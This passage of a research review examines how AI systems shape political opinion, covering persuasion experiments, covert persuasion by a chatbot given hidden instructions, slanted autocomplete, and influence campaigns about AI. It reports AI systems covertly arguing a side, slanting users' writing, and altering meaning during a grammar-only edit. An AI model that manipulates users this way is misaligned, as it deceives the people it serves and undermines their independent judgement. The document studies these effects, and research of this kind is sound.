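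One of their findings supports the more worrying explanation. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and people were barely more likely to feel that a persuader had made things up when more of its claims were false (a correlation of 0.05). If people can't screen out false claims, the accuracy of the arguments depends mostly on whoever builds and runs the chatbot. An operator who tells a chatbot to use facts, knowing that this will produce more errors, can't really claim to be acting in good faith.

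*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) proposes a way to tell good influence from bad without deciding which opinions are correct. It compares chatbots with deliberative polls, in which a random sample of citizens answers a survey, reads balanced material, discusses the issue in small groups, questions competing experts and then answers the survey again. In the experiment, 4,088 Americans discussed proposals from earlier polls with one of six chatbots that had no instructions to persuade. Of the 65 proposals, 34 were about how chatbots should behave, such as whether they should seem human.

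On average, people's views tended to shift in the same direction as in the deliberative polls. People who talked to a chatbot about travel instead showed no such pattern. Unlike the polls, however, the chatbots didn't bring Democrats and Republicans closer together. Hewitt and colleagues caution that people may reach the same opinion in very different ways, so a match with the polls doesn't prove that a chatbot persuaded them fairly.

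### How long the effects last

Battiston and colleagues surveyed 2,991 of their participants again about two months later and found no remaining difference between the groups. If the four groups were of equal size, the second survey could probably have detected the original 6.7-point effect, but it could easily have missed an effect half that size. The American presidential election and the collapse of the German government happened between the two surveys and may have outweighed the effect of a short statement about jobs.

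The effects of conversations with chatbots have lasted somewhat longer. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. For the 2026 experiments, the researchers contacted people again after five to ten months. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. The effect on donations had disappeared after four and a half months.

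A campaign that talked to voters in January would therefore have little effect left by November, but one that talked to them the week before the election might keep much of its effect until they voted. Repeated conversations might also make the effect last, but these experiments didn't test that.

### Paid attention

All the randomised experiments are limited because their participants had agreed to take part and had a reason to pay attention. Battiston and colleagues wouldn't let people continue until they had correctly answered questions about the statement they had read. Hou and colleagues discarded the answers of anyone who did badly on a reading test. In the contest with the debaters, people earned about £12 an hour for conversations that typically lasted 14 minutes, whereas outside a study most of them could have left after the first message.

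This matters most when comparing chatbots with advertisements. On Chen and colleagues' immigration figures, a chatbot would match an advertisement's total effect if it reached about two-thirds as many attentive people. But an advertisement can interrupt a programme that someone is already watching, while a voter using a chatbot has to read several hundred words and keep replying. If 10% of voters watched the advertisement and 2% finished the conversation, the advertisement would raise overall support by about 1.4 points and the chatbot by 0.4.

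The chatbot would do better if it didn't have to attract voters first. Hundreds of millions of people already talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, sometimes about politics, and they are attentive because they want an answer.

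## Experiments on influence that people do not notice

A chatbot that slipped arguments into everyday conversations for eight weeks changed opinions only about a tenth as much as one openly persuasive conversation did. That experiment is probably the most realistic test of covert persuasion so far. Biased writing suggestions had much larger effects in short experiments, where people saw the suggestions the whole time they were writing. Very little of this research is about AI as a political issue.

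### Eight weeks with a hidden aim

Velez and colleagues emailed almost five million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 of them signed up to use a chatbot platform the researchers had built. The platform could search the web, hold spoken conversations and import a user's preferences from another chatbot. For the first four weeks, the researchers paid participants small amounts for tasks such as planning a trip, to get them used to it.

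In August 2026, the researchers randomly divided 3,160 active users into three groups. They gave the chatbot used by 1,422 people a hidden instruction to argue against the user's view of universal basic income. Another 1,106 people kept the ordinary chatbot. The other 632 also kept it for eight weeks, then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income during the final survey. Everyone could earn $4 for each week with at least ten conversations on any subject.

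The hidden instruction told the chatbot to watch for conversations about subjects such as jobs, taxes or poverty and add a sentence or two about basic income, at most once per conversation. Suppose Ruth, who favours a basic income, asks how to save for a car. The chatbot might give her a sensible budget, then remark that a basic income would be an expensive way to help people in her position.

Such openings were rarer than the researchers had expected. After five weeks, only a third of the covert group had seen the chatbot mention basic income. The researchers then added an economics news story and some suggested questions about money to everyone's version of the platform, and the share rose to 60% by the end. Even so, the chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of the group's conversations.

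| Measure | Eight weeks of covert argument | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in standard deviations | 0.034 (0.000 to 0.069) | 0.36 (0.305 to 0.412) |
| Shift on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Shift in a yes-or-no vote, in percentage points | 1 (−1.6 to 3.7) | 21 (16.9 to 24.9) |

The brackets show 95% confidence intervals, roughly the range of true effects that would fit the data. The interval for the covert effect only just reaches zero. Velez and colleagues call this effect statistically significant because they had announced in advance a test for a shift in one direction only, which is easier to pass. It is safer to call the effect borderline.

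### How much of the gap exposure explains

The effect of 0.034 standard deviations is an average across all users. If the hidden instruction affected only the 60% who ever saw basic income mentioned, dividing by that share gives an effect of about 0.057 standard deviations on them. The researchers estimate 0.068 because they divide by the 51-percentage-point rise in the share of users who heard the chatbot argue its assigned side.

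Low exposure therefore explains only part of the gap. If it explained the whole gap, the covert version would have had an average effect of about 0.18 (0.36 × 0.51), five times what the researchers found. Even the upper end of the confidence interval for the people reached, 0.136, is far below 0.36.

Much of the rest probably comes from how little the chatbot said. It wrote a median of 54 words about basic income in a covert conversation, compared with 212 in an open one. Timing may matter too, since the survey measured the open conversation's effect straight afterwards, whereas many people in the covert group had last seen the subject weeks earlier. Among people whose conversations had offered an opening in the 24 hours before the survey, the estimated effect on those reached was 0.14, about two-fifths of the open conversation's effect. That estimate is rough, because those people may have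 differed from the rest in other ways.

Repetition did not seem to make the covert argument more persuasive. The researchers used people's earlier conversations to predict how many openings each person would offer for it. The third with the most predicted openings heard the argument 1.87 times on average, compared with 0.78 times for the third with the fewest, but their views shifted no more. This is a weak test because the groups differed by only about one brief remark. By contrast, *The “multiple exposure effect” (MEE)* reports that repeated exposure to similarly biased online content can cause increasingly large shifts.

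A side test suggests that hidden instructions work better when people discuss the subject at length. In the third week, before the main experiment, the researchers paid participants to talk to the chatbot about social media. For a random half, they instructed the chatbot to argue that social media is good for mental health without revealing that it was taking a side. The other half received a balanced account. The biased version moved people's views by 0.168 standard deviations (0.095 to 0.240) compared with the balanced one. The effect was 0.101 three weeks later and close to zero after nine weeks.

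The researchers hadn't registered this test in advance, and people's views about social media may be easier to change than their views about basic income. But the test is good evidence that the small effect in the main experiment wasn't simply due to the chatbot being unable to persuade people.

### Close votes, longer campaigns and users who ask

An effect of one percentage point could still decide a close referendum. Suppose two million people vote and half of them use the same chatbot. If it turned 1% of its users from no to yes, 10,000 people would switch and the margin would change by 20,000 votes. A real company would probably achieve less with the same method, because the chatbot in the experiment argued against each person's existing view, while a company that wanted a yes vote could convert only users who did not already plan to vote yes. If those were half of its users, the margin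 would change by about 10,000 votes.

The experiment can't show what would happen over several years. Weekly surveys found no sign that the effect was growing, but they included only one question about basic income and couldn't have detected a very slow rise. The researchers cancelled a survey planned for four weeks after the experiment ended because the effect was so small, so nobody knows how long it lasted.

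A company could also push a general outlook instead of a single policy. For example, it could make its chatbot sceptical of regulation in conversations about food, housing and banking as well as AI. That would give it more chances to influence users, and a user who kept meeting the same attitude might take it for common sense. Velez and colleagues point out that such a campaign would also be easier to detect, because it would change the chatbot's answers on many subjects.

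A more serious gap is the lack of evidence on users who bring up politics themselves, since they give a chatbot the kind of attention that made the open conversation effective. Such users seem to be rare. Velez and colleagues cite an analysis by Anthropic of its American users in late September 2026, in which about 0.5% of conversations concerned elections or voting and about 0.01% asked for advice on how to vote. But 0.01% of 100 million conversations would be 10,000. Users may also bring up AI more often than most policies, because they are already using it.

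People in the covert group were also slightly more likely than the ordinary users to say the chatbot was biased or trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. These differences were only about 0.12 standard deviations, and the group didn't send noticeably fewer messages. All the participants had agreed to a study that might show them persuasive material, which may have made them more suspicious than ordinary customers.

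### Suggestions that steer the writer

An assistant that completes people's sentences has an opportunity to influence their opinions on whatever they are writing about. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had an assistant that the researchers had set up to favour one side. The assistant affected both the opinions in their posts, as rated by 500 independent judges, and their own answers in a survey afterwards.

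Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues continued this work with two more experiments, which Dolan (2026) describes in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised tests in schools. Some were shown AI suggestions of about 24 words that favoured the tests, which they could accept by pressing a key. Afterwards, their opinions were nearly half a point more favourable to the tests, on a five-point scale, than those of people who wrote alone.

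One open conversation about basic income produced a shift of about the same size (0.49 points). The topics and questions were different, so the match may be a coincidence, but it suggests that covert influence can be as strong as open persuasion when people are fully exposed to it.

Another group in the first experiment read a list of the assistant's arguments before writing without help. Their opinions moved less, so new information can't fully explain the effect. People who used the assistant may have changed their views to match what they had written, or its suggestions may have kept one side's arguments in their minds. The experiments weren't designed to tell these explanations apart.

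About 30% of those who received suggestions accepted none, and the shift appeared among them too. This evidence is weaker because people who reject every suggestion may differ from the average person who wrote alone.

The second experiment tested warnings. Its 1,097 participants wrote about the death penalty, fracking, genetically modified organisms or votes for people with felony convictions, and the researchers had measured their views weeks earlier. Telling people about the bias in the autocomplete suggestions didn't reduce its effect, whether they were told before writing or straight afterwards. General warnings have offered some protection against persuasive chatbots, so how well a warning works may depend on the format. People can argue with a chatbot, but they have to read each autocomplete suggestion to decide whether to reject it.

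Most participants didn't think the assistant had influenced them. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, roughly three-quarters called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced". Mor Naaman, who led the research team, told the magazine that changing 20,000 minds in Pennsylvania could flip an election. The effect would have to last until election day, but the experiments measured opinions only shortly after people finished writing.

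### Why writers feel in control

For *Reactive Writers* (2026), Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues interviewed 19 people who had just used an opinionated assistant to write a post about social media. They replayed each person's whole writing session and asked what the person had been thinking. The assistant typically offered a suggestion when the writer paused for about two seconds, which is often when people are working out what to say next.

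Writers therefore tended to judge the assistant's idea before they had finished forming their own. For example, Ruth might be writing to her senator about a bill on AI testing. She stops to remember an accident she read about, and the assistant suggests a sentence about the cost to small companies. She rejects the sentence because it sounds too formal, but then writes a paragraph about small companies in her own words and never gets back to the accident. She could have deleted anything on the page, so she feels the letter is entirely hers.

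Bhat and colleagues also analysed the records of 1,291 writing sessions. A topic was much more likely to appear in the finished post when the assistant had suggested it, even after they accounted for text that writers had accepted directly. Some of this link may exist because the assistant based its suggestions on what people had already typed and correctly predicted what they would write next. But that can't explain why people's opinions also shifted in the randomised experiments.

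### Readers who misjudge the writer

AI can also distort debate without changing the writer's own opinion. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (2026), Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues asked 1,501 British adults to write paragraphs about political proposals. An AI model then wrote a paragraph for each person, based on a numerical rating, some bullet points or the person's own text. Writers could edit the AI paragraph until it reflected their opinion, but they changed it only 23% of the time. They preferred the AI version to their own in 63% of cases.

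About 10,000 other people then rated the paragraphs without knowing who or what had written them. On a scale from 0 to 100, the AI versions made writers seem 4.5 points more extreme and 7.8 points more confident. Readers also thought the writers were richer and better educated. Writers said they would dislike seeming more extreme, but a warning that AI tends to have this effect didn't make them edit more or choose their own text more often.

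This could mislead officials who judge public opinion by their mail. If most people who write to a legislator about AI use a chatbot, she may conclude that her constituents hold stronger views than they do, even though a real person approved every word of each letter.

The distortion also seems to make the text more persuasive. In a later experiment with 7,996 readers, the AI versions moved opinions 1.4 points more than the human ones. The advantage was about 2.9 points for paragraphs where the AI had greatly changed how the writer came across, and there was no significant advantage where the change was small.

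Asking the models to preserve the writer's position didn't clearly help. The researchers had more success when they generated several versions and picked the one that a trained model predicted would distort the writer's position least. This cut the exaggeration by about 55%, but writers preferred the AI text in 49% of cases, down from 59%. The less extreme versions also sounded less confident and less clear, which writers didn't want. Companies that compete for users therefore have little reason to fix the problem.

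A smaller study seems to contradict these results. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) found that heavy use of a chatbot led to nearly 70% more essays that took no side on whether money brings happiness. But the chatbot didn't start from a stated opinion, and people chose how much to rely on it. Those without a firm view may have been the most likely to let it write the essay. Both results could easily be true if a chatbot is vague when it doesn't know what the user thinks and too emphatic when it does.

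### How small edits can add up

A popular tool that tilts millions of posts slightly in the same direction could shift a whole population's opinion further than it shifts any single post. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) first tested for such a tilt by asking nine language models to write or improve social media posts on 13 disputed topics while preserving the author's meaning. The models still tended to push the text in a consistent direction, for example towards gun control and against atheism. Models from different companies mostly leaned the same way, so competition between them might not cancel out the bias.

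They then built a model of how opinions spread. Everyone has an opinion between 0 (against) and 1 (in favour), and repeatedly updates it:

new opinion = λ × starting opinion + (1 − λ) × average of what others seem to think

The number λ measures stubbornness. Without AI, what people seem to think is what they really think. With AI editing, each opinion reaches other people in a slightly altered form:

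apparent opinion = m × real opinion + (1 − m) × ν

Here ν is the opinion towards which the AI pulls every text, and a smaller m means a stronger pull.

Suppose everyone starts at 0.40, λ is 0.2, m is 0.9 and ν is 0.70. The AI makes a post that expresses 0.40 look like 0.9 × 0.40 + 0.1 × 0.70 = 0.43, a shift of 0.03. After reading one another's posts, people move to 0.2 × 0.40 + 0.8 × 0.43 = 0.424. Their next posts express 0.424, the AI changes those too, and opinion rises to about 0.441. It eventually settles at about 0.486, a total shift of about 0.086, which is nearly three times the AI's change to the first posts.

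The shift depends heavily on stubbornness. When everyone is equally stubborn and influence between people is balanced, the original nudge is multiplied by

(1 − λ) ÷ [λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m)]

In the example, this is 0.8 ÷ 0.28, or about 2.9. If λ were 0.6, it would be 0.4 ÷ 0.64, or about 0.6, so the final shift would be smaller than the nudge to a single post.

Tsirtsis and colleagues also ran simulations on a real network of about 80,000 Twitter users, using tilts they had measured in one of the models. When 60% of users let AI edit all their posts, the average opinion on abortion shifted by up to 8.9 times the initial nudge, the most extreme result from many combinations of assumptions. The simulated users never stopped using the tool, never discounted posts that sounded like AI, and heard no news from outside the network. Nobody has measured such a shift on a real platform, so the simulations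 show that amplification is possible but not how large it would be.

Researchers have found that influence fades after a single conversation, but this may matter less with a writing tool, because it repeats the same nudge for as long as people use it.

### Search results about whether AI is dangerous

Researchers tested biased search rankings long before chatbots became popular. Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson published the best-known study in 2015. *The Multiple Platforms Effect (MPE)*, a later paper in the same series, reports that the 2015 study's five experiments on 4,556 people in the United States and India showed that biased rankings can shift the preferences of 20% to 80% of undecided voters.

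In a later test, described in *Can biased search results change people’s opinions about anything at all?*, Epstein and Li (2024) recruited 378 Americans who said they had no strong beliefs about AI. Participants read a short paragraph for AI and another against it, then spent up to 15 minutes on an imitation of Google with 30 real web pages. One group saw the pages most favourable to AI first, another saw the most critical pages first, and a control group saw the two kinds alternate.

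In the two groups with biased rankings, the number of people who chose the favoured side rose from 124 to 155. Epstein and Li correctly report this as a 25% increase, but readers could easily think that a quarter of all participants changed sides. The two groups had 246 members, so the favoured side's share rose from about 50% to 63%, or by 13 percentage points. The 2015 percentages can be misread in the same way, because Epstein usually measures the growth in the number of people on the favoured side.

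Rankings that put critical pages first had more effect than those that put favourable pages first. On a scale from −5 (against AI) to +5 (for it), people who saw critical pages first moved 1.6 points against AI, while those who saw favourable pages first moved 0.37 points towards it. The control group moved 0.28 points against AI. After subtracting that change, the effects are about 1.3 and 0.65 points, so the critical ranking still had about twice the effect, possibly because the critical pages contained better arguments.

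The experiment probably overstates the effect biased rankings would have now. Epstein and Li collected the data in March 2016, when participants rated their familiarity with the arguments at about 3 out of 10, and people who have since formed firm views would be harder to sway. The rankings were also extremely biased, and 38% of those who saw them noticed. But in an earlier experiment by Epstein and Robertson, the 8.6% who noticed the bias shifted even further than the rest, so noticing it may not protect people. Because Epstein worked on both studies, an independent replication on a current AI question would be more convincing.

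### What chatbots write about AI and its makers

AI companies have a stake in how people think about AI regulation, but none of these chatbot and writing experiments tested what chatbots tell users about regulation or about the companies that make them. Velez and colleagues came closest with basic income, a topic they chose partly because some AI developers have taken an interest in it as a response to job losses.

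Abdulhai and colleagues asked AI models to edit students' essays about self-driving cars, and found some suggestive changes. One student had written that the technology's perks "do not outweigh the persistent cons" and that America was perhaps not ready for it. Asked to correct only the grammar, a version of Claude reversed the first claim, saying that the drawbacks didn't outweigh the benefits. It also wrote that America wasn't ready until it could introduce the cars efficiently and "truly reap their advantages". A student who trusted a grammar check might not have noticed these changes. The researchers picked this passage as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often models make AI products sound better.

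A company can change its chatbot's slant on political subjects. Tsirtsis and colleagues tested the feature on X that uses the chatbot Grok to explain other people's posts. They gave Grok 39 posts in favour of abortion rights and 39 against, and classified 1,170 of its statements. Of the statements about posts in favour, 35% supported the post's position, compared with most of those about posts against. The difference was no longer statistically significant when the researchers removed a single guideline asking for insights "challenging mainstream narratives" from the published instructions. The guideline doesn't mention abortion, so X may not have intended this effect.

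A fairly simple way to test whether chatbots favour their own makers would be to ask two companies' chatbots to score both companies' safety records. Suppose chatbot A gives company A 8 out of 10 and company B 6, while chatbot B gives both companies 7. Company A may have the better record, since its average score is higher. But each chatbot scores its own maker one point higher than the rival chatbot does, which would be evidence of bias if it happened consistently.

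This test would miss a bias that all chatbots share, such as a tendency to play down the need for regulation. To detect that, researchers would have to compare the chatbots' answers with those of human experts who disagree with one another. They would also have to test how the models edit text, because a model's stated opinions only roughly predict how it changes other people's writing. The correlation between the two was 0.41 in the data from Tsirtsis and colleagues.

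### The European ban on manipulative techniques

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act has prohibited AI systems that use subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones, in some circumstances. The ban applies only if the technique aims to materially distort people's behaviour, or has that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also lead them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, in a way that causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

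A company that secretly told its chatbot to argue against a bill on AI testing would probably be using a purposefully deceptive technique. The ban's other conditions would be harder to prove. If the effect were as small as in the basic income experiment, a court might doubt that the company had materially distorted anyone's behaviour, and it isn't clear that changing someone's opinion of a bill counts as significant harm. The ban would be even harder to apply to a writing assistant that shifts people's opinions because of its training, since nobody designed it to manipulate and users can read every suggestion.

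Tsirtsis and colleagues examined other parts of EU law and concluded that the biases they found are legal. The AI Act treats systems intended to influence elections or voting as high-risk, but a tool for improving posts isn't intended to do that. The Act's rules on labelling AI-written text about matters of public interest don't apply when a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. The Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess risks to public debate and elections, but courts may not count a slight bias in users' posts as one of those risks.

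Enforcement would also depend on detecting political slant. Velez and colleagues suggest that outside auditors could ask a chatbot the same questions repeatedly and watch for politically slanted changes in its answers. That might not be enough, because their own chatbot argued for basic income with some users and against it with others, depending on what each had said before. An auditor would have to pose as many different users and continue each conversation long enough for the chatbot to find an opportunity to persuade.

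## Documented campaigns to shape opinion about AI

Investigators have exposed covert campaigns on both sides of the American debate over AI. The evidence that these campaigns existed is often good, but there is hardly any evidence that they changed many minds, mostly because nobody measured their effect on opinion. Many of the investigators also have a stake in the debate.

### Chinese accounts posing as Americans

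In June 2026, OpenAI announced that it had banned two groups of ChatGPT accounts that probably originated in China. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) calls one group's work the "Data Center Bandwagon" campaign. Its operators asked ChatGPT, in Simplified Chinese, for English comments and cartoons blaming data centers for higher electricity bills. Accounts that were probably fake then posted the results on X as if they came from ordinary Americans.

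The operators based their posts on a regional newspaper's reporting about the rising cost of securing enough power for peak demand, and they linked to genuine stories. The campaign was still manipulative in the same way as the "Neighbors for Growth" leaflet, because it hid who was behind it.

OpenAI thinks the operators worked for a private Chinese technology company with provincial governments as clients. They also harassed Chinese dissidents and uploaded a report on how to create Facebook accounts that look like real people's and avoid detection. A contractor may satisfy a client just by producing many posts, so the campaign is weak evidence that China's leaders had a serious plan to stop American data centers.

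The other group ran a campaign that OpenAI calls "Tech and Tariffs", which criticised American trade and technology policy. One of its users described the accounts as a "water army", a Chinese term for coordinated accounts that flood a platform with comments. OpenAI linked them to other X accounts that falsely claimed ChatGPT had leaked their data. That link is less certain because it is based on how the accounts behaved. For example, accounts from both groups quoted the same post within a few hours of each other.

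Neither campaign seems to have reached many people. OpenAI found no evidence that the data center posts had spread meaningfully beyond the operators' own activity. It placed "Tech and Tariffs" in Category One of the Breakout Scale, the lowest category, for campaigns that stay on one platform and don't spread. OpenAI needs data centers and was a target, so it has an interest in making foreign interference look serious, which makes its admission that the campaigns reached few people more credible. But only OpenAI can see the prompts, so outsiders can't easily check its account of who wrote them.

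On 27 August, X reported a similar finding. It had identified 200,000 accounts in suspected Chinese influence operations, of which about 200 (0.1%) had posted about AI and energy, according to *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage* (Walker, 2026). The posts included cartoons of data center operators getting rich at the public's expense, much like the material OpenAI described, so the two companies may have found some of the same accounts. X belongs to Elon Musk, whose AI business depends on data centers.

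Two hundred accounts can't plausibly explain the change in public opinion. Annenberg found that opposition to data centers rose 12 points between the spring and the summer, which amounts to about 31 million of the country's roughly 260 million adults. To cause that rise, each account would have had to change the minds of more than 150,000 people. Other accounts may have escaped detection, but Walker also notes that real people were crowding into council meetings to object.

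### When foreign media repeat true stories

The New York Times reported in July that China, Russia and others were trying to inflame the debate over data centers. The article relied mainly on an analysis by Alethea, a company that sells intelligence about online threats. Alethea found pro-Kremlin accounts blaming data centers for electricity costs, Chinese state media republishing satellite images of data centers near homes, and Iranian media calling the American building boom reckless. The company warned that this activity could lead to "stalled permits" and "radicalized opposition".

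In *All Smokescreen, No Fire in Data Center Foreign Influence Claims*, Richards (2026) accepts that the posts are real but disputes what people conclude from them. Much of the material was accurate American journalism. Accounts that appeared pro-Russian had reposted thermal images first broadcast by PBS, and Chinese outlets had repeated reporting by Reuters and the New York Times about electricity bills. Many of the posts were for audiences outside the United States. Richards thinks that grouping these posts with fabricated content makes ordinary news look like disinformation.

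Alethea doesn't really dispute this. It told Richards that foreign actors often don't invent falsehoods, probably because they don't need to. It also said that its analysis "does not attempt to measure impact", so its warning about stalled permits is a forecast.

*From dark money campaigns to official narratives* (People's Daily Online, 2026) retells an investigation by the American magazine WIRED into a covert campaign that promoted American AI. The Chinese state outlet published the article under its own name, so readers could see its source. China's government obviously had a motive for spreading the story, but that doesn't make WIRED's reporting less accurate.

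There are still reasons to worry about foreign interference. Investigators are more likely to catch careless operators, such as these, who used an American chatbot. OpenAI says that China's covert operations put more emphasis on Chinese models that run on the operators' own computers, where OpenAI can't see the prompts. There is also a precedent from 2022, when a pro-Chinese network of fake accounts attacked the mining company Lynas over its planned Texas plant for processing rare earths, a market that China dominates.

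Foreign operators could probably do more damage by concentrating on one place. A convincing fake residents' group might achieve more with a county board than thousands of unread posts. But none of OpenAI, X or Alethea has reported that such a group stopped a project. Richards seems to be right about the evidence so far, although it's still sensible to keep looking.

### Fake accounts on Nvidia's side

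Model Republic's *Hundreds of fake accounts defended Jensen Huang and attacked lawmakers* describes a covert pro-industry campaign in which more than 400 apparently fake accounts took the side of the chipmaker Nvidia on X, Bluesky and Reddit from November 2025 onward. They mostly opposed export controls, the rules that limit which AI chips American companies may sell to China. They also dismissed concerns about AI safety and insulted members of Congress who criticised chip sales.

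Most of the accounts claimed to belong to Americans, such as day traders and a nurse's aide. The Midas Project, which publishes Model Republic and is critical of the AI industry, traced the accounts to an Israeli influence operation that claims to have gone out of business. The accounts also supported one side in Sudan's civil war, so the operators probably work for whoever hires them.

Nobody has shown who paid for the posts about chips. Nvidia said it had recently become aware of the accounts and had failed to identify their source. The posts favored Nvidia's interests, but that doesn't prove Nvidia ordered them, because other companies and investors also profit from chip sales to China. As with the Chinese campaigns, the investigation documents what the accounts posted but doesn't show whether the posts persuaded anyone.

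### The money behind Leading the Future

Leading the Future, the AI industry's best-funded political campaign, is mostly public. It is a network of super PACs, launched in August 2025, that campaigns for light regulation and a single set of federal AI rules that would override state laws. It supports Democrats and Republicans through separate committees, Think Big and American Mission respectively. In October 2026, it added Building the Future, which backs candidates who favour data centers. Its leaders argue that light regulation is crucial in the race against China, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026).

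Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a page in a spending tracker run by the writer Molly White, puts the committees' combined fundraising at $80.8 million. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, together gave another $25 million. Those four people supplied about 93% of the money.

Leading the Future has also announced larger totals. NOTUS reports that the network claimed to have raised $125 million in the second half of 2025, but this included money raised by nonprofit groups that don't have to name their donors. A later figure of $140 million also included money that donors had only promised. Neither total can be fully checked against election filings.

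### Advertisements that leave out AI

The industry's super PACs and their pro-regulation rivals both campaigned mostly on issues other than AI. The Texas Tribune (2026) describes an American Mission advertisement that called Chris Gober, a Republican candidate for Congress, a "MAGA warrior". It mentioned technology investment to "defeat China" but not AI. Think Big, which belongs to the same network as American Mission, praised a Democrat in Utah for having "fought back against MAGA", according to *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026), which examined more than 300 online video campaigns.

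The contrast was sharpest in New York, where Leading the Future opposed Alex Bores, a state legislator running for Congress who had co-written the RAISE Act on AI safety. Its advertisements attacked him for having worked at Palantir, a technology company that supplies the immigration enforcement agency ICE. Wright pointed out for CNN that Joe Lonsdale, one of Leading the Future's backers, co-founded Palantir. Bores said he had left the company because he objected to its work for ICE. NBC News reported that a committee supporting him replied with advertisements about "right-wing billionaires".

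These advertisements are hard to classify as overt or covert. Viewers can see that someone wants them to vote against Bores, but they can't easily see that the sponsor cares about AI, because the name "Think Big" doesn't mention it. A viewer who supports AI regulation but votes against Bores over ICE has helped to defeat an author of a law she likes. In Wlezien's model of voting, the advertisement has increased the weight she gives to immigration without changing her opinion of AI.

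Some candidates campaigned openly against the industry. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) counted 136 federal and governors' races in which Democrats or their allies ran advertisements about holding technology companies to account. By some estimates, they spent $60 million on these advertisements. The group found only two such advertisements from 2020 to 2024 that mentioned Big Tech.

Tech Oversight, which advocates stricter rules on technology companies, argues that campaigns wouldn't have spent so much without first testing the message. The spending is reasonable evidence of what strategists believed would work, but it doesn't show that the advertisements won votes.

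### What the super PACs got for their money

AI super PACs on both sides spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections. *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026) covers the closest races, including those below. Leading the Future's main opponent was Public First, a network that wants stronger safeguards. In this table, "Public First" refers to that network, not the polling firm of the same name.

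| Race | Leading the Future | Public First | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York's 12th District, Democratic primary | $8.1 million against Bores | About $15 million for Bores | Bores lost |
| South Carolina, Senate | $4.8 million for Darline Graham (R) | – | Graham lost by 4.4 points |
| Montana's 1st District | $590,428 for Aaron Flint (R) | – | Flint lost |
| Florida's 25th District | $259,574 for Jared Moskowitz (D) | $857,426 for Scott Singer (R) | Moskowitz won |
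| Nebraska, Senate | – | $274,485 for Pete Ricketts (R) | Ricketts won |

Leading the Future's main target, Bores, lost his race, but the result is weak evidence of voters' views on AI. Public First spent nearly twice as much on the race and lost, and the winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) quotes Bores as saying that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI". Leading the Future didn't celebrate his defeat, and *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (Axios, 2026) quotes a critic who took this as a sign that the group knew it wasn't responsible.

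In South Carolina, the spending became an issue. Graham's opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won. But Democrats did well across the country, so Graham might have lost even without the industry's spending. Most Republicans whom either network backed in close races lost.

A super PAC can improve its record by supporting candidates who are almost certain to win. In March 2026, Leading the Future's candidates won all three of its first Republican primaries, in districts that Axios' *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (2026) described as safely Republican. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) reports that Fairshake, the cryptocurrency super PAC on which Leading the Future was modelled, won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite but only 10 of 18 competitive ones.

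Sledge found that by late October, AI super PACs had put only 5% of their direct spending into contested general election races. Observers told him the groups had realised how unpopular AI had become. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that Leading the Future still had just over $20 million at the end, so it hadn't simply run out of money. Stan also reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October that AI money in politics clearly wasn't working.

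The money could still influence legislators without changing many votes. Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) reports that White told NPR these groups largely want to send a message to other candidates. A state senator thinking of sponsoring an AI bill may drop it before the public hears of it if she remembers that someone spent $8 million against Bores. Nobody can tell from election results how often this happens. The losses in November may have made the threat less frightening.

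### Influencers who don't name the sponsor

Build American AI, a nonprofit affiliate of Leading the Future, runs policy campaigns. WIRED's *A Dark-Money Campaign Is Paying Influencers to Frame Chinese AI* describes how the group used lifestyle influencers to promote the American AI industry. On 1 April, for example, Melissa Strahle told her 1.4 million Instagram followers that the country should invest in American-made AI. She labelled the video an advertisement but didn't say who had paid for it.

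The campaign then turned to China. A marketing agency called SM4 offered influencers deals such as $5,000 for one TikTok video. The sample script had a creator say she had "just learned" that China was trying to beat the United States in AI, and that it might get her children's personal data and take American jobs. An SM4 staff member said the goal was to shift public debate subtly. itbb's *The Influence Machine* adds that the agency wanted female influencers with left-of-centre audiences.

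WIRED learned of the campaign because SM4 invited the magazine's reporter Taylor Lorenz to take part, and other creators confirmed the details, which is strong evidence that the offer existed. Jesse Hunt, a spokesman for Leading the Future, defended the campaign as a way to take its message to "the broadest possible audience". OpenAI and Palantir denied directly supporting it, according to a summary of the investigation in Elektrine's *The Bad Place*.

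The main deception is the phrase "just learned", which presents an advocacy group's script as a mother's own discovery, something her followers have less reason to question. The claim that China wants to lead in AI is true, and someone could make the same argument openly. WIRED didn't measure whether the videos changed opinions, and Strahle's 1.4 million followers aren't proof that they did, since many of them may never have seen the post.

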